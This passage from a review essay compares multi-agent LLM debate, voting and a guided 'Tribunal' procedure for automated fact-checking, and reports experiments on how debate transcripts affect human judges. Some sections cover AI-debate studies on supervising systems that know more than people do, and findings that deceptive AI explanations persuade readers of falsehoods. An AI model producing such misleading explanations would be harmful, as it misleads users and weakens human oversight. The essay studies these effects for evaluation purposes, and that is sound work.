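Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues ran such a test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026). For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they prepared one packet, usually of eight passages. Each packet mixed the answers that human fact-checkers recorded for the claim with similar answers written for other claims. Every method used the same packet, and none could search for more passages.

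The sample has 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. Always answering "refuted" would therefore be right for 35% of the claims, compared with 61% on the development set that He and colleagues used.

The single judge reads the packet once and gives one of the four verdicts. In the vote, the same judge reads it five times with the passages in a different order each time, and a tie counts as "not enough evidence". The Tribunal works as follows:

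1. An advocate and a challenger read the packet separately. Each puts forward quotations and states whether they support or refute the claim. The advocate looks for the strongest case and the challenger for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
2. Code discards any quotation that does not appear in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations in context, without knowing who proposed them or for which side. It decides whether each one shows the claim to be true, false or neither.
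4. Code accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding meets some further rules, for example about dates.
5. If all the accepted findings point the same way, code gives that verdict. If they point both ways, the verdict is "conflicting evidence". With no accepted findings, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough evidence".

The advocate and the challenger never answer each other, so the Tribunal is not a debate by the definition Motger and colleagues proposed. The experiment tests the guidance (opposing roles, rules of evidence and an independent review) without an exchange of arguments.

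The table gives the results for Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, in every role.

| Method | Correct verdicts of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge, with the Tribunal's verdict wherever it gave one | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote scored 3.3 points higher than the single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), and the combination scored 3.0 points higher (95% interval 0 to 6.0). Both gains are small, given that each method used about five times as many tokens as the single judge. The combination used slightly more tokens than the vote but took less time.

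Pavlíček and colleagues had earlier compared the same 9B judge and Tribunal on two sets of 100 claims, using retrieved web pages. The judge was right on 50 claims in the first set and 39 in the second. The Tribunal was right on 47 and 36, and used about twelve to thirteen times as many model calls. Answering "refuted" every time would have been right on 66 and 60.

### Why did the Tribunal do worse alone?

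On the 166 claims where the Tribunal gave a verdict, it was right on 130 and the judge on 121. The Tribunal fell behind overall because it abstained on another 132 claims. Abstaining was correct for 34 of those, whereas the judge was right on 63.

The sample also put the Tribunal at a disadvantage because it included 45 claims labeled "conflicting evidence". The Tribunal can return that verdict only if the auditor accepts findings on both sides, which happened in two of 958 verdicts across all versions of the Tribunal. It got none of the 45 claims right, and the judge got seven. Without those claims, the judge's lead would shrink from 22 claims to 15.

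One abstention concerned the claim that "tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP", which human fact-checkers had refuted. The packet contained three figures for tourism's share: 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B judge and two larger judges refuted the claim. In a Tribunal with larger models, the advocate and the challenger both quoted the three figures against the claim. The auditor agreed with them and noted that the figures covered 2017 to 2020. But a rule in the code requires the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison, and this claim states none, so the code rejected the finding. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

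The rule would sensibly stop the 2008 figure from being used to refute the Nigeria claim. In the Kenya case, though, every figure was less than half the claimed share, so the exact year hardly mattered.

Relaxing this rule would recover only some of the lost verdicts. In the 9B Tribunal, the advocate and the challenger proposed 388 findings, and the code accepted 208. It rejected 129 because the auditor judged that the quotation established neither side. Its rules blocked only 24 findings on which the auditor had agreed with the proposer.

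### The larger judge was less accurate

Replacing the 9B judge with a 27B model from the same family lowered the score from 186 to 156. The larger judge answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. Its other answers were correct slightly more often (81% against 75%).

One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet confirmed the attack and the sentence but not the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge answered "not enough evidence". The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the 27B judge arguably followed the instructions more closely, even though its answer counted as wrong.

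The set-up may have favoured the small model. The researchers developed the judge's prompt with the 9B model and did not adapt it for the others. They also ran every model compressed to four bits, to fit on one machine, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results therefore don't show that larger models are worse at fact-checking, or how a Tribunal would perform with models that reason at length.

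The packets also made the task easier than real fact-checking, because they contained short answers by human annotators instead of whole web pages. Each method ran only once, and 300 claims are too few to detect most differences below about five to eight points. The Tribunal scored 32 claims below the vote, which is well beyond that range, but the one-claim difference between the vote and the combination is too small to show which is better.

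### The auditor matters most

Pavlíček and colleagues tried six assignments of models to the Tribunal's roles. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Two Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on only 72% to 75%. One version used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as the challenger with no visible harm, although that model was right on only 99 claims as a judge.

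The Tribunal therefore works much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. If its auditor often fails to decide, so does the Tribunal. The judge also mattered more than the debaters in D2D and DebateCV.

A larger auditor did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. In each of the six versions, between 77% and 81% were correct. The largest improvement came from a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor, which raised the 27B judge's correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But the 9B judge alone also reached 186, and it took 46 seconds per claim instead of about 260.

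### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second opinion helps only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. The researchers expected an auditor from another model family, Google's Gemma 4, to be more independent of the Qwen judge. To measure this, they compared how often two methods are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ), where *c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

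Here *c*ₒ is the observed share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies. κ is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always coincide.

The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were each right on just over half the claims. If their errors were independent, they would have been both right or both wrong on about 50% of the claims. Instead, this happened on about 89%, giving a κ of 0.78. They were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen judges were different sizes, and their errors overlapped less, with a κ of 0.52.

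The Gemma auditor didn't make the Tribunal more independent either. On claims that the 27B Qwen judge had got wrong, the Tribunal with a Gemma auditor gave 59 verdicts, and 32 of them were also wrong. With a Qwen auditor of similar size, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong.

Pairing a model that decides readily with one that hesitates worked better than pairing models from different families. The Tribunal whose errors least resembled those of its judge (κ = 0.34) gained the most, ten points, and the one whose errors were most similar (κ = 0.65) gained the least, three points. Six Tribunals are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason for caution about panels such as PROClaim's, which rely on models from different families to make different errors.

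### Verdicts without relevant evidence

In another test, the researchers removed the fact-checkers' answers and left only passages written for other claims, so the best response was usually to make no decision. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the 9B Tribunal on 38, and the 27B judge on 21. The difference between the 9B judge and the 9B Tribunal could easily be chance.

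One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned "a prank website called React 365". The 9B Tribunal's advocate and challenger both quoted this phrase accurately and used it against the claim. The auditor accepted it as evidence that the claim came from a prank website, and the Tribunal answered "refuted".

Of the Tribunal's 38 such verdicts, 28 matched the fact-checkers' label, perhaps because some passages happened to be relevant or because the model could answer correctly without them. But requiring a quotation did little to stop the small model from giving verdicts without proper evidence.

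### Does the exchange of arguments add anything to a vote?

The Tribunal leaves out the exchange of answers that defines most debates. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested that exchange directly in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven datasets, then read one another's answers and revise their own. They took a vote on the answers before and after the revision. The table gives average accuracy in percent for debates in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

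| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote on the first answers did best with both models and needed only five calls, compared with fifteen for the two-round debate. Most of its lead comes from two mathematics datasets. On the other five, which are closer to fact-checking and cover medicine, formal logic, common sense and similar subjects, the two-round debate roughly matched the vote, scoring about a point higher with Qwen and about a point lower with Llama.

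#### Why a debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain this result with a mathematical model. They treat a debater's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The debater draws a ball to choose its answer. It then reads the whole group's answers, including its own, and for each one adds a ball of that answer's colour.

Say that each urn starts with ten balls, six of them for the right answer. Each debater is then right with probability 0.6, so of five answers, three are right on average. After adding five balls, the debater has on average nine right ones out of 15, which is again 0.6. In general, if *S* is the number of balls, *p* the share for the right answer and *n* the number of answers read, the expected new share is

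(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A debate may move a debater towards the truth or away from it, but these changes average out to zero, a process mathematicians call a martingale. A vote does better because it combines several independent answers. With two possible answers, a vote on the five first answers would be right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% after one round of debate, because the same answers have then influenced all the debaters.

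This model's weakness is that its debaters only count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. That leaves out the main way debate could help. The researchers therefore checked real debates and found that the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed nearly flat from round to round, so the small models they tested behaved much as if they were only counting answers.

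The model also implies ways to improve a debate. With Qwen, average accuracy would rise above 82% if debaters never abandoned a correct answer, but applying that rule requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute is to have debaters sometimes adopt the majority's previous answer. In the researchers' follow-up test, this raised the two-round debate's accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

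*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two other changes, starting with more varied answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them, and giving more weight to confident answers. If right answers counted for 1.5 balls in the example and wrong ones for one, the expected share of right balls would rise from 60% to about 63%. Weighting by confidence helps only if the models are more confident when they are right, but Xu's panel was highly confident when it wrongly refuted the face-mask claim.

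### Correct answers lost in debate

Debate can lower accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, groups of three debaters answered questions and then discussed them for two rounds. The ten groups combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in different ways. On common-sense questions, the vote after the debate was less accurate than the vote on the first answers in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It was also less accurate in seven groups on general knowledge, but more accurate in six on school mathematics.

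Debaters changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other debater shared it, which is when the group most needs them to keep it. A debater that is right about a claim most models misjudge would be in that position.

Most of the losses came from weaker models. The largest was on general knowledge, where the score of a group of one Llama and two Mistral debaters fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, the score never changed by more than 0.8 points.

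### When debate helped a great deal

Some tasks give a very different result. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out from the characters' statements who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either. Three debaters each solved the whole puzzle alone. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character before moving on.

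The share of individual debaters with a complete solution rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. These gains are much larger than any in fact-checking.

The study compares the same debaters before and after the discussion, so it doesn't control for the extra computation the discussion uses. A single model that went back over the puzzle character by character might also have improved a lot. The puzzles suit debate better than most fact-checking does, because every debater has all the information and can test a proposed solution against the statements.

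Wu and colleagues found that the strength of the models mattered most and that mixing different models helped modestly. The order of discussion, a second pass and showing the debaters one another's confidence had no clear effect. When most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of the teams. Few debates overturned a wrong majority, but those that did contributed most to accuracy.

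### Comparisons with equal computation

Two studies from 2026 gave debates and single models equal computation and reached different conclusions. Neither involved fact-checking.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each method the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested it on questions that required several facts in sequence. In the debate, two debaters answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a model that wrote the final answer. With a limit of 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0% and debates 38.0% across four models and two datasets. At every limit except 100 tokens, which left no room for useful reasoning, the single model was the best method or statistically tied with the best.

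Some models were exceptions. On one dataset, with the 500-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% in a debate and 60.0% alone. However, Gemini did not reliably follow the limits. A single call tended to stop reasoning well before its limit, while several calls together produced more reasoning, so the debate may have used more computation than the limit suggests.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect single models to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model has in front of it and *M* the messages that debaters write from *C*. Then

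*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can omit information from the original text but can't add any, so a model that made perfect use of the text would do at least as well as one that read only the messages.

Real models don't make perfect use of a text, as HerO's error on the Nigeria claim showed, and a debater can point out what another has missed. Tran and Kiela accept this and expect debates to become competitive when a single model uses its material badly. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary of their tests, debates became competitive only when the text was heavily corrupted, not when distracting sentences were added. The inequality also applies only when the final model reads just the messages, so it doesn't cover DebateCV, where the judge has the evidence as well as the arguments.

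*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), the study that favours debate, used two sets of reasoning questions. With equal computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher than a vote, and a method in which one model merges the answers of several others scored 2.7 points higher. The gains from voting levelled off early, but debate and merging kept improving as computation increased, especially on harder tasks.

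This is some evidence that debate is worth considering when the budget is large, but Pavlíček and colleagues note that the 1.3-point lead is within the study's margin of uncertainty. They also report that no method using an 8B model, however many calls it made, was as accurate as a single call to a 70B model of the same family. For general reasoning questions, then, choosing a stronger model mattered more than choosing between a debate and a vote. In their own Tribunal experiment on fact-checking, model size had the opposite effect, probably in part because of the prompt.

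### What can a debate add that a vote can't?

The strongest argument for debate is that it can bring in new evidence. The urn model and the inequality both assume that the debaters have only the evidence they started with. If an objection leads to another search, that search can turn up a fact that voting on the old evidence could not supply. Tool-MAD's debaters also did better with different search tools than with the same one, a benefit that a vote among copies with identical passages can't provide.

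But a single model can search too, and SAFE did about as well as the three debaters of Ning and colleagues. Searching again doesn't always help either. In the earlier test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge could search once more and then give a second verdict, but this didn't change whether it was right on any of the 100 claims.

Some evidence also supports debates among different models. Pavlíček and colleagues cite *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2024), in which using several model families brought the largest gain and debate among copies of one model was ineffective. But a vote can also combine different models, so we would need to compare the debate with such a vote to show that the discussion helps.

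A guided procedure also leaves a record that a person can check, such as the Tribunal's list of accepted quotations, while the vote of five leaves only five separate explanations. But the Tribunal's record may not be sound. In the earlier test on retrieved pages, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's mistakes, but its reasoning for two of those corrections was faulty. The share of its verdicts with a valid justification is therefore at most the 77% to 81% that were correct. The researchers have not yet had people read the findings, and they don't think the record alone settles the comparison in the Tribunal's favour.

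### Fact-checking by search, without debate

Systems without debate provide another benchmark. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, which combines language models with web search. It collects news reports related to a claim and calls the claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing datasets.

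Evidence quality made a large difference. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Deciding by a simple majority of the evidence often worked less well than using a threshold chosen for the purpose.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers to check 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. Published verdicts are much less likely to leak into the results with claims this new than with AVeriTeC. At a threshold of 25%, RealTiCheck's F1 score for supported claims was 0.83, rising to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed. At a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts.

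How good these scores are depends on the mix of true and false claims. If 70% of the claims were true, a program that always answered "supported" would have an F1 of 0.82. The test is still closer to a newsroom's work than any of the debate experiments are, and researchers could run a debate system on the same test with the same evidence.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reduced cost further by using a model with only 4 billion parameters, which plans searches, summarises the results, searches again if necessary and gives a verdict. It scored 76.4% on AVeriTeC, compared with 72.8% for DebateCV. The comparison is not controlled, because ClaimCheck searched the live web and may have found newer or more revealing pages. Still, the result shows that a small model can match published debate systems by organising the search well.

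Web search alone is not enough, however. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding between true and false. They did poorly even with reasoning and web search, but improved when given carefully selected evidence.

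### Would newer models change the result?

Most of the fact-checking debates used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The Tribunal used Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5, which are recent but small enough to run on one machine. PROClaim used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, and *More Debate, Same Evidence* used GPT-5.5. None of these debates ran on the strongest models available in late 2026.

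Stronger models may have less to gain from debate. Tran and Kiela review research in which the advantage of using several models shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, debate helped GPT-4o-mini more than GPT-4o. Better models may also bring less variety to a debate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow.

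Stronger models, however, seem to abandon fewer correct answers during debate. Debating copies of itself hardly harmed GPT-4o-mini, and the better debaters in the logic puzzles resisted wrong majorities more often. If current models defend a correct minority view more reliably, their debates could beat a vote where older models' debates did not.

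## Do debate transcripts help people judge claims?

Even if a debate gives no better verdicts than a vote, its transcript may still be useful. An editor deciding whether to publish a verdict can search the arguments for mistakes. Someone who believes a false claim may give it up after reading the reasons against it, even if the word "refuted" alone would not have changed their mind. These uses conflict somewhat, because a persuasive transcript helps only when its verdict is right, and checking works only if readers can resist a transcript that is wrong. Experiments therefore need to show people transcripts with correct verdicts as well as transcripts with incorrect ones.

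### ED2D's test with readers

Han and colleagues did this with ED2D, their debate system with assigned sides and evidence from Wikipedia. They recruited 200 native English speakers, and each judged ten true and ten false claims from Snopes25. Half of the participants received claims on which ED2D's verdict was right, and the other half claims on which it was wrong. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of four conditions:

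- the claim alone;
- the claim with ED2D's verdict, the full debate and the retrieved evidence;
- the claim with the article by Snopes's professional fact-checkers;
- the claim with both explanations.

Participants knew that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and they could earn a bonus for accurate answers. They answered "true" or "false", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the claim, how willing they were to share it and how well it matched their own values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

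| Claims | Claim alone | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, its transcripts raised readers' accuracy by 14 to 17 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the transcripts were as persuasive as the experts' Snopes articles, but this slightly overstates the result, since Snopes readers scored another five to eight points higher. The two were closer on belief in false claims, which readers rated at 2.85 after an ED2D transcript and 2.77 after a Snopes article, compared with 3.46 after seeing the claim alone.

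When ED2D was wrong, its transcripts lowered readers' accuracy by about 17 points. Average belief in false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44, and willingness to share them rose from 3.09 to 3.55. Belief in true claims fell from 4.28 to 2.95. Accuracy fell most on political and entertainment claims, and it fell more on current events than on older knowledge.

An accurate Snopes article only partly offset the harm from a mistaken ED2D debate shown beside it. On false claims, the article alone raised accuracy by 21.6 points compared with no help, while the article and debate together raised it by 8.4 points. On true claims, readers who saw both also answered more accurately than people who had no help, although their average belief was slightly lower than with the claim alone (4.05 against 4.28).

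ED2D was wrong on 99 of the 448 claims in Snopes25. Weighting the table's rows by how often each case occurs, we estimate that readers would judge about 65% of the whole set correctly with the claim alone, 73% with ED2D, and 86% with Snopes, whether or not they also read ED2D's debate. The transcripts would help someone who had nothing else to read, but they would add nothing overall to an expert's article. A reader who accepted every ED2D verdict without reading the debate would be right 78% of the time, so the transcripts did not enable people to spot the system's mistakes.

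The experiment had no group that saw only ED2D's verdict. It therefore can't separate the influence of the arguments from that of the label.

#### Did readers learn anything lasting?

After the main task, three of the groups judged ten new claims without help. The control group, which had seen no explanations, was right on 66.9% of them, and the group that had seen correct ED2D explanations was right on 75.9%. The group that had seen correct Snopes explanations was right on 78.4% of the true claims and 84.8% of the false ones. Those two figures average 81.6%, although the paper gives 78.6%.

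The gain after reading ED2D's debates is encouraging, but each group had only 25 people. Nobody took this test after reading debates that ED2D got wrong, so we don't know whether those would have made readers worse at judging new claims.

### COVID-19 claims: a debate or a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examines how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, particularly on subjects where people already hold strong beliefs. Participants were given the arguments without a verdict and acted as the judge.

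The 121 claims came from Check-COVID, the dataset that PROClaim's designers also used. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

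Judges first answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate format, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In the comparison format, which the paper calls consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about half the time. Both formats ran for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The copies of GPT-4o could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the wrong answer. The judges had no access to the sources, so they had to rely on the arguments. They answered again at the end.

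There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after them.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. In an earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the format made less difference when AI models did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate between AI models and 80% after advice from one. With human debaters and advisers, the figures were 84% and 74%. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the humans, and the AI advisers were much worse at defending a wrong answer. A debate protects people from a persuasive but mistaken adviser, so it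 helps less when the adviser argues badly. GPT-4o may have argued for falsehoods more convincingly than the earlier models.

The latest version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate change claims. It reports a 4 to 10% advantage for debate across COVID-19 and climate claims, so the advantage was probably smaller on climate.

#### The effect of prior beliefs

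Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, so debate's lead over it was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. The lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two leads (*p* = 0.13).

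Debate was better at helping judges keep right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Mainstream judges changed from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among judges of either view who began with a wrong answer and a confidence of at least 70, debate corrected 33% and the single adviser corrected 42%. That difference could also be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that debate is better at changing firmly held false beliefs.

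#### Did the judges know when they were right?

A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(*c* − *o*)²,

where *c* is the judge's confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident adds only 0.01 when right but 0.81 when wrong.

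The score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after a debate and much worse after hearing a single adviser. In both formats, people who reported more than 80% confidence were right less often than they thought.

#### How fair was the comparison?

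The sessions with a single adviser all came first. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore selected and had some practice. Their first answers were only 1.8 points more accurate than those in the earlier sessions, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But careful people may learn more from any discussion, which could explain part of debate's lead.

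Debate's lead over a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If those rates held, an adviser that was right on about 70% of claims would leave judges as accurate as the debate did, and a more reliable adviser would make them more accurate. ED2D was right on 78% of the claims in Snopes25. So debate is most useful when people don't know how reliable the adviser is, or have reason to think it is trying to mislead them.

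#### Simulated judges

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models. After a debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly and the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged 70.7% correctly, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. When GPT-4o received a real participant's age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other details, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also received them. It is unclear why personal details would make a model better at judging facts.

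These models imitated people poorly. After a debate, GPT-4o gave the same answer as the human judge 66.1% of the time with the personal details and 67.9% without them. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Designers still need to ask people to find out how they will respond to a transcript.

### Showing two sides or defending one verdict

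The ED2D readers saw both sides of an argument, as the COVID-19 judges did, but they also saw which side had won. Seeing the winner seems to matter more than whether the text is a debate. A third experiment compares one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and the evidence itself.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge deliberately difficult claims that others had written from Wikipedia. People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% with a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same paragraphs. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

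The average hides the same problem as in the ED2D experiment. The next table splits the results of all three studies by whether the AI supported the right answer. Each cell shows readers' accuracy without the AI's help, then with it.

| What people read | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ED2D's debate and verdict (Han and colleagues) | 65.5 → 80.8 | 64.2 → 47.0 |
| A single adviser on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.9 → 83.9 | 60.9 → 37.4 |
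| A single explanation by ChatGPT (Si and colleagues) | 61 → 87 | 49 → 35 |

The claims and participants differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But ED2D's readers saw a full debate between opposing sides, and a wrong verdict still lowered their accuracy by 17 points, about as much as a wrong one-sided explanation did in the other studies. Once a judge has declared a winner, people may assume that the losing side's case has already failed.

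Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT write one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false, and showed people both without a verdict. This reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, as the debates did in the COVID-19 study, but they were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia paragraphs alone. Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs didn't improve accuracy either.

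Access to evidence explains why the two studies reach different conclusions about two-sided arguments. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, and judges couldn't read the sources in either format. The other study compared two-sided arguments with reading the evidence oneself. An opposing argument is valuable to someone who can't check anything, but less valuable to someone who has the relevant pages and two and a half minutes. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with the evidence paragraphs were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had ChatGPT's explanation.

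### Why are wrong explanations convincing?

The ED2D experiment did not test showing people only a label, which is an important omission because a label alone can mislead them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included this condition in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. In their experiment, 1,192 people rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true") and could revise the rating after feedback from an AI. Some saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a short reason written by GPT-3.

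A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a misleading reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the reason lowered it by another 0.72. The label therefore caused about 70% of the harm. This suggests that much of ED2D's influence on its readers, whether it helped or misled them, came from the verdict rather than the debate.

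Misleading explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This result may not be typical of AI explanations, since the researchers generated several for each headline and kept the best. They also hadn't planned to make that comparison.

People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against misleading explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after such an explanation. Self-rated knowledge is often a poor measure of actual knowledge, so this doesn't show that experts are easier to fool.

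Explanations were less successful at convincing readers of false headlines when their reasons didn't establish the verdict. One false headline announced a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April, and the misleading explanation described a bus tour for another campaign. Even if the tour was real, it isn't evidence of that event, and a reader can notice this without looking anything up.

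ChatGPT's explanations contained similar clues. One correct claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". Anyone reading closely can reject both points. An outdated figure is harder to catch because the argument built on it may be logical. People who relied on ChatGPT often said that its quotations had convinced them, even when the reasoning or the quotations were wrong.

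### What do fact-checkers ask for?

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. Above all, the fact-checkers wanted explanations detailed enough to let them repeat the check: which sources the system had looked at, which search terms it had used, why it had selected certain evidence and which part of that evidence had determined the verdict. These professionals treat an explanation as a guide to what they should check. One said of an AI's sources, "I would still click through to each of those sources".

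Debate systems meet only some of these requirements. An ED2D transcript includes the evidence and the objections to it, but that evidence comes from Wikipedia. The fact-checkers look for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings. One avoided news reports because they add interpretation.

They also found confidence scores unhelpful without reasons. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another would have liked to read that the system was unsure because a report's author had often had papers retracted. D2D's judges produce similar numbers when they divide their points. An editor can see from a score of 18 to 17 that the debate was close, but not which evidence is in doubt.

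A complete record of the debate may not be a good explanation. The fact-checkers described their research as chaotic and their published articles as a straight path through it. One organisation starts each article with a short list of arguments, and its staff keep working on the article if those arguments don't lead to the verdict. A debate system could provide a similar list and link each argument to the relevant part of the transcript. Professionals may also respond differently from the members of the public in the experiments above. Warren and colleagues cite research in which written explanations helped laypeople recognise false information but did not help journalists.

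### What a transcript must show

Whether a reader can catch an error depends on what kind it is. The table lists some things that could cause a debate to wrongly refute the Nigeria claim, and what would expose them.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | What the reader needs to see |
|---|---|
| The winning side presented the 2008 figure as current | The date of the source next to the figure |
| A quotation left out the words "in the north" | The whole passage, with a link to the page |
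| The judge ignored a sound argument for the claim | That argument, and the judge's reason for rejecting it |
| The search missed the newer report | The search terms and the dates of all the pages found |

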